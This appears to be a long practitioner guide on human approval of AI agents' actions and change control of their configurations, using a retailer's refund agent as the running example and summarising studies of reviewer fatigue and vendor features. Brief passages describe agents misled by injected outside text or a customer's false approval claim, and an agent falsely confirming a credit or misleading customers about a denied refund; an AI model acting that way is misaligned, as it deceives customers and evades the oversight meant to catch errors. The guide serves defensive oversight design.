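|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio, approval for individual tools | A person in the channel where the agent runs | A description of what the agent intends to do | Roadmap lists only approve, approve for the session and deny | Roadmap doesn't specify |
| Copilot Studio, request for information | The first assigned person to respond | A message and a form | Yes, they can supply values for later steps | Workflow waits for the emailed form |
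| Copilot Studio, multistage approval | Assigned people at each stage, or AI | Details chosen by the builder | No, they approve or reject | Approvers answer in Teams, Outlook or a web portal |
| ServiceNow supervised mode, in a workflow | The support user | The agent's conversation | They can reply with input | Workflow waits for the support user; autonomous mode skips approval |
| Salesforce Coworker | The employee who asked | The proposed change | Setup page mentions only confirmation | Change waits for the employee |
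| Amazon Bedrock user confirmation | The application's user | The function and its parameter values | No, they confirm or deny | The company's own application must handle it |
| Glean | The user | A confirmation card | Settings page mentions only approval | Blocked, or runs without review if an administrator allows it |

A company should check that the Copilot Studio features are available before it designs around them. Microsoft's roadmap entry of 1 September 2026 listed approval for individual tools as "in development", with general release planned for that month but not confirmed. The status of the other two steps, request for information and multistage approval, is also unclear. Microsoft's release plan gives 30 January 2026 for the general release of the first, and a notice reproduced by itelio gives 15 October 2025 for the second. But Microsoft's connector reference labels both as previews,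 which Microsoft says aren't meant for production use.

Amazon Bedrock has a second option, called return of control, for companies that need more than a yes or no. It sends the proposed call to the company's own application, which can check it, change the parameters or reject it. The retailer could use this to send a proposed refund to a supervisor for approval, but it would have to build the approval screen and implement the deadline itself.

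### Gates that cover less than their names suggest

Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's agent for keeping cloud systems running. In its "Review" mode, it proposes a fix and waits for an administrator to approve it. Microsoft says this applies only to infrastructure operations, such as restarting a service. The agent can still send emails and post to Teams without approval, although a manager who turned on Review mode might reasonably expect it to hold an email to customers about an outage. A company that wants to hold messages too has to add separate controls on the email and Teams tools.

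The general setting defaults to "Review", but the settings for individual incident plans and scheduled tasks default to "Autonomous" and override it. An administrator could therefore see "Review" on the main settings page while a nightly task makes changes unsupervised.

Other products have similar gaps. Creatio's approval policies start in "Observe" mode, which logs the agent's calls but doesn't block them. This is a sensible way to test a policy, but someone has to switch it to "Enforce" before it blocks anything. Copilot Studio's approval switch applies to one tool in one agent, so it has to be set separately for another agent with the same refund tool. Dataiku's approvals work in the main sequence of a structured agent but not inside its loops, where an agent might issue one refund after another.

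The retailer can find most of these gaps by triggering every write action in a test system, once in a conversation and once on a schedule, and noting which ones stop for approval.

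## How well reviewers catch an agent's mistakes

An approval step protects the retailer only if the supervisor notices when a refund is wrong. The test for when review is worthwhile assumed that he catches 60 percent of wrong actions and almost never blocks a correct one. The 60 percent figure is roughly in line with experiments, but people block correct actions more often than the test assumed.

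### One request on four different screens

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, published in November 2026, reports the most direct test of approval screens. The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set, and half were legitimate.

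| Screen | What it showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | The description, plus details such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Full log | The same, plus the user's restriction and every earlier step in time order | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
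| Consequence | The same facts as the log, organised around a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

With the conventional prompt, people approved more than half of the requests they should have refused. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts, which also more than doubled the time they took. Approvals of forbidden requests fell by 31 points while refusals of legitimate ones rose by only 6, so people didn't simply become more suspicious.

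The benefit of organising the same facts around their consequence is less certain. After adjustment for differences between tasks and people, the consequence screen reduced wrong approvals by about 8 points compared with the log, but the plausible range is from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with either screen. The paper suggests that one sentence may be too short to explain a long chain and that a diagram might work better, but nobody has tested that.

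Wrong refusals matter too. If the retailer's supervisor reviewed 400 refunds in a day and refused 8 percent of the correct ones, he would turn away more than 30 customers who were owed money.

These rates may not match those in a real office. The volunteers had no training in the work and faced no consequences for errors, so a supervisor might do better. But half of the requests they reviewed were bad, which gave them a reason to stay alert. If the agent gets 2 percent of refunds wrong, the supervisor sees 49 correct ones for every mistake and may become less alert.

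### Approving more and commenting less

The way people review can change over several months, which a 20-minute experiment can't show. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. They wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. They approved the code in 27.9 percent of the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent of the latest tenth. The share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent, and the number of comments per review fell by 22 percent.

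Yu and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is habituation, in which people pay less attention to something they have seen many times without trouble. They checked several other explanations:

- **Everyone may have become more lenient during 2025.** In a model that included both the date and each reviewer's experience, experience predicted approval and the date hardly did.
- **The agents may have submitted smaller changes.** The median size stayed about the same.
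- **Reviewers may have become more lenient about all code.** In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 38 percent in January to 29 percent in June. Approval of agents' code rose from 31 percent in January to 42 percent in July.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the checks don't rule out an improvement in the agents' code. Better agent code would also raise approval of agents' work without affecting approval of people's work. The drop in comments suggests less careful reading, but good code needs fewer comments. The study didn't measure how many faults got through, so it can't show that the reviewers became worse at finding them.

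People can also be careful with only some kinds of checks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a command, without looking closely.

Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were no more careful than other developers. Of those who knew of one, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how much each person used agents. A training session about other companies' accidents may therefore do little to make the retailer's supervisors review more carefully.

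### File mishaps that approval didn't prevent

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents that deleted, overwrote or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. The harm had happened in 158 of the reports, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses.

Failures in user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had chosen to let the agent run without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine whatever code the file contains. A few reports had both problems.

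Zhong and colleagues attribute much of the automatic approval to fatigue, since users may otherwise face hundreds of prompts in one session. But 105 out of 290 isn't the failure rate of human review, because people rarely file a report when they read a prompt, refuse it and lose nothing. Failures in the software's own safeguards also contributed to 218 of the reports, so a careless approval was often only one of several failures.

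### From programmers to finance and service staff

The retailer's refunds should be easier to check than code. A refund card can show the price, the amount and the earlier refunds in four lines, whereas code can run to hundreds of lines and have no single right answer. But refunds are also more repetitive, and a supervisor with a queue to clear has less reason to care about each one than a programmer who will have to maintain the code.

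Programmers can often turn off their own approval prompts, and had done so in most of the review failures that Zhong and colleagues counted. A refund supervisor usually can't turn them off, unless the product offers something like approval for the whole session, but he can still click "approve" without reading the request.

The retailer couldn't tell this from his approval rate. If 2 percent of refunds are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98 percent of requests and one who reads nothing approves 100 percent. The retailer needs to know how many of the wrong refunds he caught.

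Direct tests of finance or service staff approving an agent's changes are hard to find. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer than the programming studies. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants whose approval was required for every action let through 40.3 percent of the overreaching ones and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

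Reviewers were much better at stopping actions that looked harmful than ones that looked helpful. Only 21 percent approved a public post saying that the user was travelling, but 88 percent approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Reviewers may also approve the £20 refund to the customer who only asked where her parcel was, since it looks like good service.

Court staff who check debt claims do work closer to a finance approver's. When a debt collector sues someone who doesn't respond, the collector can ask the court for a default judgment. Staff at the Los Angeles court spend an average of four minutes per case checking more than a dozen requirements, including whether the amount matches the documents. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 judgments the court had granted. They found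 that 4 percent should have failed outright, 10 percent were for too much money and 32 percent needed corrections before being granted. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the requirements they audited, although six had defects serious enough to stop the judgment.

No AI agent made these requests, and legal papers take longer to read than a refund card. But the staff were experienced and were checking records against clear rules, and they still missed serious errors when they were short of time.

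### Two Citi errors that passed human checks

In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders to Revlon, the cosmetics group, but it also sent them about $894 million in loan principal. *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake*, an account of the case by the law firm Armstrong Teasdale, describes the bank's "six-eye" procedure. One person entered the payment, another checked it and a third gave final approval, but none of them noticed the error.

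According to BTW Media, all three people believed that selecting one field would keep the principal inside the bank, but the instructions required three fields. The final warning did not show the total or that principal would leave the bank. Some lenders refused to return their payments, which totaled more than $500 million, and a trial court sided with them. Mayer Brown (2022) reports that an appeals court later ruled for Citibank.

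In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error (Fortune, 2025). A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the entry was posted, and the bank reversed the entry several hours later. No money left the bank. Citigroup said that a payment of that size could not have gone through and that its other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*).

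The Revlon payment shows why three approvals can catch few more errors than one. If two reviewers each miss 40 percent of errors independently, both will miss only 16 percent. But reviewers who share a wrong idea about what a field does will all miss the errors that idea causes, and a fourth person looking at the same screen probably would too.

Spotting the $81 trillion credit took no special knowledge, so a better explanation on the screen might not have helped the two employees who missed it. A coded limit would have stopped the credit at entry. The employee who found it was looking at account balances, while the other two had looked at the transaction.

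These cases are known because the checks failed, so they don't show how often such checks fail. Lake reports that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, down from 13 the year before, but doesn't say how many errors the bank's reviewers caught.

### Four hundred requests a day

During the agent's first weeks, when a person approves every write, the retailer's supervisor has 400 refunds a day to review. At 45 seconds each, they take five hours of uninterrupted work. With 2 percent of refunds wrong, he has eight mistakes to find, an average of one every 37 minutes. At the court's four minutes per case, 400 requests would take almost 27 hours.

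Halving the number of refund requests a reviewer checks could help him catch more mistakes, even though some mistakes would never reach him. Suppose he tires by the afternoon and catches only 40 percent of the day's eight mistakes, an average of 3.2. The retailer then sends him only the riskier half of the refunds, which contains six of the eight mistakes. If the lighter load raises his catch rate to 60 percent, he catches an average of 3.6.

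If the reviewer's attention doesn't recover, he catches only 2.4 mistakes, fewer than before the change. The change helps only if his catch rate rises from 40 to at least 53 percent. If the retailer picked the 200 requests at random, they would contain only four of the mistakes, and he would have to catch 80 percent of them to match the original result. The retailer therefore needs a good way to choose which requests to send him.

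Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled the same effect with 125 actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a threshold number of requests, after which its reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20 percent. With a threshold of 25 requests, sending every action for review let through 57 percent of the risky actions, while sending only 64 percent of actions let through 42 percent of the risky ones.

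This result follows from the assumed rate of fatigue, as Turan points out, and the model hasn't been fitted to real reviewers. The retailer could learn more by comparing its supervisor's catch rate in the first and last hours of a shift.

### How well the remedies hold up

Yan's study suggests that people won't necessarily become stricter just because they have fewer requests to review. For one group, a language model allowed eight of the 18 actions automatically and asked the participant about the other ten, including all seven that overreached. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with eight for those asked about every action, but they approved 46.1 percent of the overreaching actions, slightly more than the other group did. A session of 18 actions is probably too short to tire anyone, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from halving a long queue.

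Letting people set their own rules did worse. Yan had another group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

It is also risky to automate whatever staff always approve. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. The retailer should carefully check a sample of those actions before it stops asking staff to approve them.

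Another way to reduce interruptions is to hold an agent's changes and review them together at the end. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that does this. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted users less. On 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed and undid it in eight, and the system held the other three for the user to review. The researchers didn't test whether users would notice the damage in those three. The method could suit draft journal entries, but a refund due today can't wait for a weekly review.

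**Showing the consequences.** The approval-screen experiment supports giving reviewers the relevant facts more strongly than it supports the way it arranged them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. The retailer should therefore judge a new screen by how many mistakes supervisors catch with it, since they may like a screen that doesn't help them catch more.

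**An AI pre-check.** Besides deciding which requests a person sees, a model can check them first and give the reviewer a recommendation. Worledge and colleagues had 66 law students review 12 debt cases each. Half had an AI assistant that gave a recommendation on every requirement and quoted the passage it relied on. Those students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the students working alone and took 26 percent less time per requirement. They also caught 17 of the 18 cases in which the collector asked for more than its original claim allowed, while the students working alone caught 11.

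The students sometimes followed a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. The quotations probably helped, because checking a quoted line is quicker than searching 55 pages. On a refund card, the equivalent would be "price paid: £39" with a link to the order.

A pre-check shouldn't replace review of the requests it marks as safe. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on US food-assistance payments. Even when the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, only 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors if staff reviewed flagged cases alone, compared with 27 if staff also carried out ordinary reviews. This is another reason for the retailer to keep sampling refunds that go through without review.

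The Citi cases suggest that a second reviewer should see different evidence from the first. For a change to a supplier's bank details, one employee could compare the request with the supplier's letter while another phones the supplier on a number already on file. This takes too long for refunds, but the retailer changes bank details far less often.

**Planted errors.** Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose slipping known errors into an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. They don't test whether this keeps people more alert, but it would directly measure the supervisor's catch rate. If the retailer planted four wrong refunds a day, it would have about 50 results after two and a half weeks. If the supervisor caught 30 of them, his true catch rate would probably be between 46 and 74 percent.

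If the supervisor approves a refund planted to test him, code must stop it from being paid. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may use the results to judge staff. A supervisor who fears a bad score may start refusing anything unusual, so the retailer should also count his wrong refusals.

**Rotation.** Mitchell and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both recommend moving people between tasks, but neither tested it. Among reviewers who dealt with several coding agents, approval rose by similar amounts for three of the four agents, although the numbers were small, so moving the retailer's supervisor from the refund agent's queue to another agent's might do little. An afternoon of handling refunds himself would give him a real change of task and keep him familiar with the work he is meant to check.

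### Can approval by people scale?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents weakens the skills it requires, because people who mostly approve routine work lose practice at judging it and are less ready to deal with unusual cases. Much of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from people's own reports, so it is only suggestive for AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues want companies to give reviewers breaks, training and better tools, and they reject the view that human oversight will become unnecessary.

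*Top ServiceNow exec on clients delivering ‘life-changing’ results with AI agents* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that Paul Fipps, a ServiceNow president, said some clients "can't rely on humans" to keep agents in check. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it benefits if companies believe this. But the volume of work gives his claim some support. At one client, the bank Standard Chartered, 77 percent of employees' requests no longer reach the staff who used to handle them.

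There is also evidence that software can stop some violations better than people can. In the study of the four approval screens, the monitoring program ran without a human reviewer and blocked forbidden actions itself. In 120 runs that included outside text meant to misdirect an agent, harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with another. The program also stopped four legitimate tasks with each model. It relied on a complete record of the agent's steps and blocked more legitimate work when parts were missing.

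Defenders of human review reply that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results, and that better tools will make the work manageable. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine only returns results, while an agent asks permission to act. The law-student study gives the defenders some support, since students using the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of seven requirements, though most differences were only a point or two.

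Having a supervisor approve only the exceptions might scale, though approving every action clearly doesn't. If the retailer's agent grows from 400 refunds a day to 4,000 and the rule check holds 3 percent of them, the supervisor has 120 to review, which takes an hour and a half at 45 seconds each. It may take longer, because the refunds that code can't decide are likely to need more than 45 seconds.

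## Controlling changes to topics, actions and instructions

A supervisor sees only the refunds that the rule check holds, so anyone who can edit the rules can control which refunds he sees. A mistaken edit to the agent also affects every later conversation, not just one order as a clerk's mistake would. The retailer therefore has to control edits to the agent as carefully as it controls the agent's changes to business records.

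### How a small edit changes what the agent does

A model reads most of its configuration as text, and small differences in wording can change which action it takes. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) describes coding tasks in which replacing the verb "write" with "discuss" could switch a model from calling a tool to answering in text. The verb was in the user's request, and the paper's main model is small. But an agent's instructions are in the same prompt as the request, so changing their wording could plausibly have a similar effect. If someone at the retailer changes "discuss a refund with the customer" to "arrange a refund for the customer", the edit looks like a minor wording change but may lead to more refunds.

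Changes to an action's description matter too. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that editing only a tool's description could greatly increase how often models chose that tool over competing ones. A livelier description of the goodwill-credit action could therefore lead the agent to give credits where it used to make refunds.

An edit can also do less than its author intended. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) tested coding agents on 80 tasks before and after a rule was added to their written guidance. On average, the rule raised the share of tasks in which agents took the required action by 23 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 62 percent and gained 19 points, so it still skipped the action in about one task in five. A retailer that adds the rule "always check the return case first" has to test how often the agent follows it.

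### What needs to be under control

The table lists the parts of the configuration, each with a change that might look harmless.

| Part | Change | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | "Help with returns" becomes "Help with returns and orders" | Order queries reach a topic that can pay refunds |
| Instructions | "Discuss" becomes "arrange" | The agent makes more refunds |
| Action descriptions | The goodwill credit gets a fuller description | The agent gives credits instead of refunds |
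| Action code | The delivery-date action gains an optional price field | The agent can change prices |
| Filters | The condition changes from "verified" to "not empty" | A customer whose status is "failed" gets through |
| Permissions | The agent's account joins the service team's group | The agent gains everything the team may do |
| Knowledge sources | Someone uploads a draft returns policy | The agent promises terms the retailer hasn't adopted |
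| Model version | The vendor upgrades the default model | Any behaviour may shift, although nobody at the retailer edited anything |

ServiceNow's *AiAgent*, a reference page for developers, lists some settings that are easy to forget, including the events that start an agent, the kinds of long-term memory it can use and the number of times it can run a tool automatically (ten by default).

Changing one part of an agent often means changing another. ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide* lists these dependencies in a table. For example, someone who removes a tool should also remove any mention of it from the instructions, and someone who adds a tool that changes records should check whether it runs without supervision.

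### One change, from request to release

Cross reports that Pat Casey of ServiceNow advises treating changes to an agent's configuration like changes to production software, with version control, documented testing and formal approval. Suppose the retailer's agent for US customers can refund up to $50 without approval, and the retailer wants to raise that limit to $200. The change could go like this:

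1. **A named owner requests the change.** The customer-service manager asks for it and will answer for the result. Her reason is that supervisors review 40 refunds a day between $50 and $200 and reject very few.
2. **The retailer assigns a risk class.** The change lets the agent pay out more money unseen, so it goes in the highest class. If a review costs $2 and catches 60 percent of errors, a $200 limit makes sense only if the agent gets fewer than one in 60 of these refunds wrong. The supervisors' past decisions give an estimate. If they rejected 0.6 percent for genuine mistakes, the agent's true error rate is about 1 percent.
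3. **An editor makes the change in a test copy.** The $50 figure turns out to be in the rule check, the agent's instructions and the approved text about refunds. If he changes only the rule check, the agent will keep telling customers that a $120 refund needs a supervisor. He also has to raise the limit on each customer's 30-day total, which is $100, or any refund above that will still wait.
4. **He compares the new version with the old one, line by line.** The comparison should show the new limits and nothing else. If it also shows a reworded instruction left over from other work, he should take that out.
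5. **Testers run both versions on the same requests.**
6. **Someone other than the editor approves the release.** The finance manager sees the comparison and the test results. Her recorded approval also gives the auditor evidence of how the retailer controls program changes.
7. **The retailer releases it on a quiet weekday morning.** Supervisors are at work, and nothing else changes that day, so staff can trace any odd behaviour to this release.
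8. **Staff watch the results.** For two weeks they carefully check all of the newly automatic refunds, about 560 in total. One in 60 would be about nine, so the retailer decides in advance that it will stop if they find ten wrong.
9. **If the change goes badly, the retailer goes back to the old version.** This restores the $50 limit but doesn't recover any refunds the agent has already paid.

### Testing behaviour that varies

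The coded limit is easy to test with refunds of $199.99, $200 and $200.01. The model's part is harder to test because its behaviour varies between runs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points to methods that check for properties that should hold in every run, rather than comparing exact outputs. At the retailer, for instance, refunds on an order should never exceed what the customer paid, and rewording a request shouldn't change the amount.

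*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh set. The fixed set shows what has changed since the last version, while the fresh set can reveal problems with requests that the old tests didn't include. It also proposes a simple measure of change:

D = the share of requests x for which g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)

Here g(x) is the kind of outcome a version produces for request x, such as answering, refusing, sending the case to a person or carrying out an action. Suppose the retailer runs 400 requests and 52 outcomes differ, so D is 13 percent. If 45 of those are refunds between $50 and $200 that used to wait for a supervisor, the new limit explains them. Someone should read the other seven. Some may be ordinary variation, so the retailer should also run the old version twice and count how many outcomes differ without any edit. D doesn't detect a wrong refund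 amount when both versions made a refund, so the retailer should check amounts separately.

Running each request once is a poor way to find out what has got worse. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, gave 900 test questions to three successive GPT models, 50 times each. They found 202 cases where a newer model was reliably worse at a question than an older one. Comparing one run from each model would have flagged only 87 of these, along with 88 cases where the newer model wasn't reliably worse. Running 400 requests 50 times each would mean 20,000 conversations, so the retailer might run most requests five times and save the 50 runs for those that move money.

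The tests should check the order record as well as the reply. In one of Sadon and colleagues' refund tasks, the user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but none of the agent's tools can issue one. A test that checks only the reply could pass an agent that falsely confirms the credit. The retailer's test should compare the order before and after, and pass only if there is one refund, for the right amount, with nothing else changed.

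An agent can also follow a bad instruction perfectly. In another of these tasks, the agent has instructions never to say that a refund was denied, but to say that the request is with the finance team. Nobody has sent the request to that team, so an agent that follows the instructions misleads the customer. Testers should therefore judge the result against what the retailer wants, because a test based on the instruction's wording would pass this reply.

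The retailer should design some test requests to make the agent do something wrong. In a third task, a customer claims in a ticket comment that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund. ServiceNow found its salary fault through tests like these, and Cross recommends making them part of every change. They matter more at the new limit because a customer who deceives the agent could gain four times as much. The tests should include false claims of approval, several refunds just below $200 and requests to pay for the same item twice.

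### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the testers run 300 refunds between $50 and $200 and the agent gets all of them right. If its true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the tests therefore rule out error rates above about 1 percent, but not lower ones. In 50,000 refunds, a 1 percent error rate would mean 500 wrong ones.

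This is the rule of three, the approximation used earlier to estimate how many error-free refunds would justify dropping a review. For n tests without a failure, the highest plausible error rate p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so when p is small, it is close to 3/n.

| Tests with no failures | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong actions in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
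| 30 | About 10% | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

For the new refund limit, the agent must get fewer than one in 60 cases wrong (about 1.7 percent), so 300 tests without a failure are enough. A single failure would raise the upper bound on its error rate to about 1.6 percent, which is still just within the requirement.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real work. Running six requests 50 times each gives 300 results, but these are little help in predicting how the agent will handle other requests. A set of 300 different requests taken from past refunds would be much better for estimating the error rate. Repeated runs of the same request are useful for checking whether a particular behaviour has changed.

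### Emergency changes

Suppose the agent starts refunding postage on every return one Saturday. The duty supervisor should be able to turn off the refund action or restore the previous version without approval, since the worst result is a queue of customers waiting for refunds. She should not be able to raise a limit or add a permission without approval.

Somebody then has to correct the fault, but the main development copy may be full of unfinished work. Microsoft's *ALM for Copilot Studio Agents* recommends keeping a second development copy that matches the live agent. An urgent fix goes from there to the test copy and then into production, without the unfinished work. The editor must make the same fix in the main development copy, or the next ordinary release will bring the fault back.

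A second person can approve an urgent fix by phone after a short set of tests, as long as someone does the full review the next working day. The retailer should count its emergency changes. If there are several a month, staff are probably using the emergency route because it is quicker.

### The unauthorised edit to Grok

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company already reviewed changes to its prompts, but said that this one had bypassed that review. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change.

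xAI announced three remedies, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It would publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every change, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed. This was the second such incident in three months. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

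All of this is xAI's own account. If it is right, no technical barrier stopped whoever made the edit from putting it live without a review. The second remedy addresses that. Publishing prompts helps outsiders notice a bad edit after it has taken effect, but it would be a poor choice for the retailer because customers who knew the limit could claim $199. The retailer can get a similar benefit privately by having a program compare the live configuration with the approved one every hour and alert the owner and the finance manager to any difference.

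The edit to Grok was easy to notice because millions of people could see Grok's answers. A change that made the retailer's agent slightly too generous might go unnoticed for weeks.

### What the platforms offer

**Salesforce** separates editing an agent's script from running it. According to *The New Agentforce Metadata and Development Lifecycle* (Rivas and Ramesh, 2026), a builder edits a draft, tests it in a simulation that doesn't affect real data, and then commits it, which turns it into a version that can run. Activating a version is a separate step. Reviewers can compare two script files directly, whereas in the older builder they had to compare several scattered technical files.

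The script refers to actions but doesn't contain their code, so reactivating last month's agent won't bring back the $50 limit if the $200 limit is in the refund action's code. The retailer also has to restore the earlier code.

Editing a topic that several agents shared used to change all of them at once. Salesforce now lets builders make a copy that belongs to one version of one agent. Rant's *Agentforce changes in the Winter '26 release* explains that builders previously had to copy topics and actions by hand when they created a new version. Without those copies, edits meant for the new version often changed the old one too, so returning to the old version would not have undone them.

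Salesforce's tools can also deploy a committed version that goes live immediately. A company that uses this option has to get approval before deployment because there is no later step where it can stop the release.

**Microsoft** recommends separate environments for development, testing and production. A solution packages the agent with everything it depends on, and reaches production in a form that nobody can edit there. Deployment pipelines move the solution between environments, can require approval at each stage, and record who deployed what and when. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* lists automated agent evaluations as generally available since March 2026. Since April, a company can also trigger them from its own workflows, so a failed evaluation can block a release.

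The sealed package doesn't contain every setting. Microsoft suggests storing thresholds in environment variables, and each environment keeps its own values for them. If the refund limit is stored this way, someone with access to production could raise it from $50 to $200 without deploying anything. If a developer leaves a test limit of $5,000 in the package, it can also override the correct value in production. Microsoft's *Establish an application lifecycle management strategy* lists other settings that staff must configure by hand after each deployment, including manual authentication, web-channel security and sharing.

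**ServiceNow** lets builders create, test and switch between versions of an agent, but according to its *Version control for AI agents and agentic workflows* (2026), versions cover the "List of steps" field, which holds the agent's instructions. Going back to an old version would therefore leave a newly added tool in place. A builder can also make a new version live with a single toggle when creating it. Developers who define the whole agent as code can keep its tools and access rules under version control too.

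| | Salesforce | Microsoft Copilot Studio | ServiceNow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing versions | One readable script file | Component files in Git, a version-control system | Named versions of the instructions, or the agent's code |
| Testing before release | Simulation, or a separate sandbox | Development and test environments | A test page that can run inactive versions |
| What going back restores | The agent's script | The earlier package, if the company redeploys it | The instructions |
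| What staff can still change in production | New agent versions, the agent account's permissions, the default model | Variable values, authentication, channels and sharing | The live instructions |

Changing an agent directly in production can cause problems later, even if the edit is correct, because Salesforce blocks future deployments if the agents in the test and production systems don't match (*Use Metadata to Move an Agent to a New Org*). The file formats also changed during 2026, according to Gearset, which sells deployment tools. The retailer should therefore practise restoring an old version before it needs to.

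A change log should show who made each edit, when, and the values before and after. Microsoft's pipeline history covers deployments, and ServiceNow's activity page shows which version of the instructions ran, but not who edited them. Salesforce's Setup Audit Trail is a general log of administrators' changes. On any platform, the retailer can make one harmless edit to each part of the configuration and check which edits appear in a log.

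### When the vendor changes the model

The retailer's agent can also change when the vendor replaces the model. In Copilot Studio, agents start with a default model that Microsoft upgrades periodically. Choosing a different model doesn't entirely avoid this, because an agent falls back to the default if its chosen model is unavailable.

Microsoft usually gives notice before it changes the model an agent uses. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the default in late October 2025, companies could turn on a setting to keep the old model for 30 days. A notice reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* gave builders from 30 April to 30 May 2026 to test their agents before Microsoft began moving them from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, with the option of one 30-day delay. According to itelio, the simpler "declarative" agents in Microsoft 365 Copilot moved to GPT-5.1 in January 2026, and its *Copilot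 extensibility* dates their move to GPT-5.2 to late March. A company that needs six weeks to test and approve a new model would have spent more than half the time between those two moves on testing and approval.

A newer model can be better on average but worse at something the retailer needs. When Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on following instructions, the average score rose by 1.9 percentage points, but the newer model was reliably worse on 8.3 percent of the prompts. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking and hardly at all when the marking ignored small differences in format. A person might not notice those differences, but a program that expects an amount in a particular format might reject one written differently. Xu and Wu chose difficult benchmarks on which scores could change, so the share of affected requests at a retailer would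 probably be smaller.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signs that would predict which correct answers would become wrong after an update. It found none that worked in every case, so the retailer has to run its own tests.

Vendors may also change a model without changing its name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months. The checks detected 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 services from seven providers. They measure shifts in the probabilities that a model assigns to its next word, so they can detect a change but can't show whether the model's behaviour got worse.

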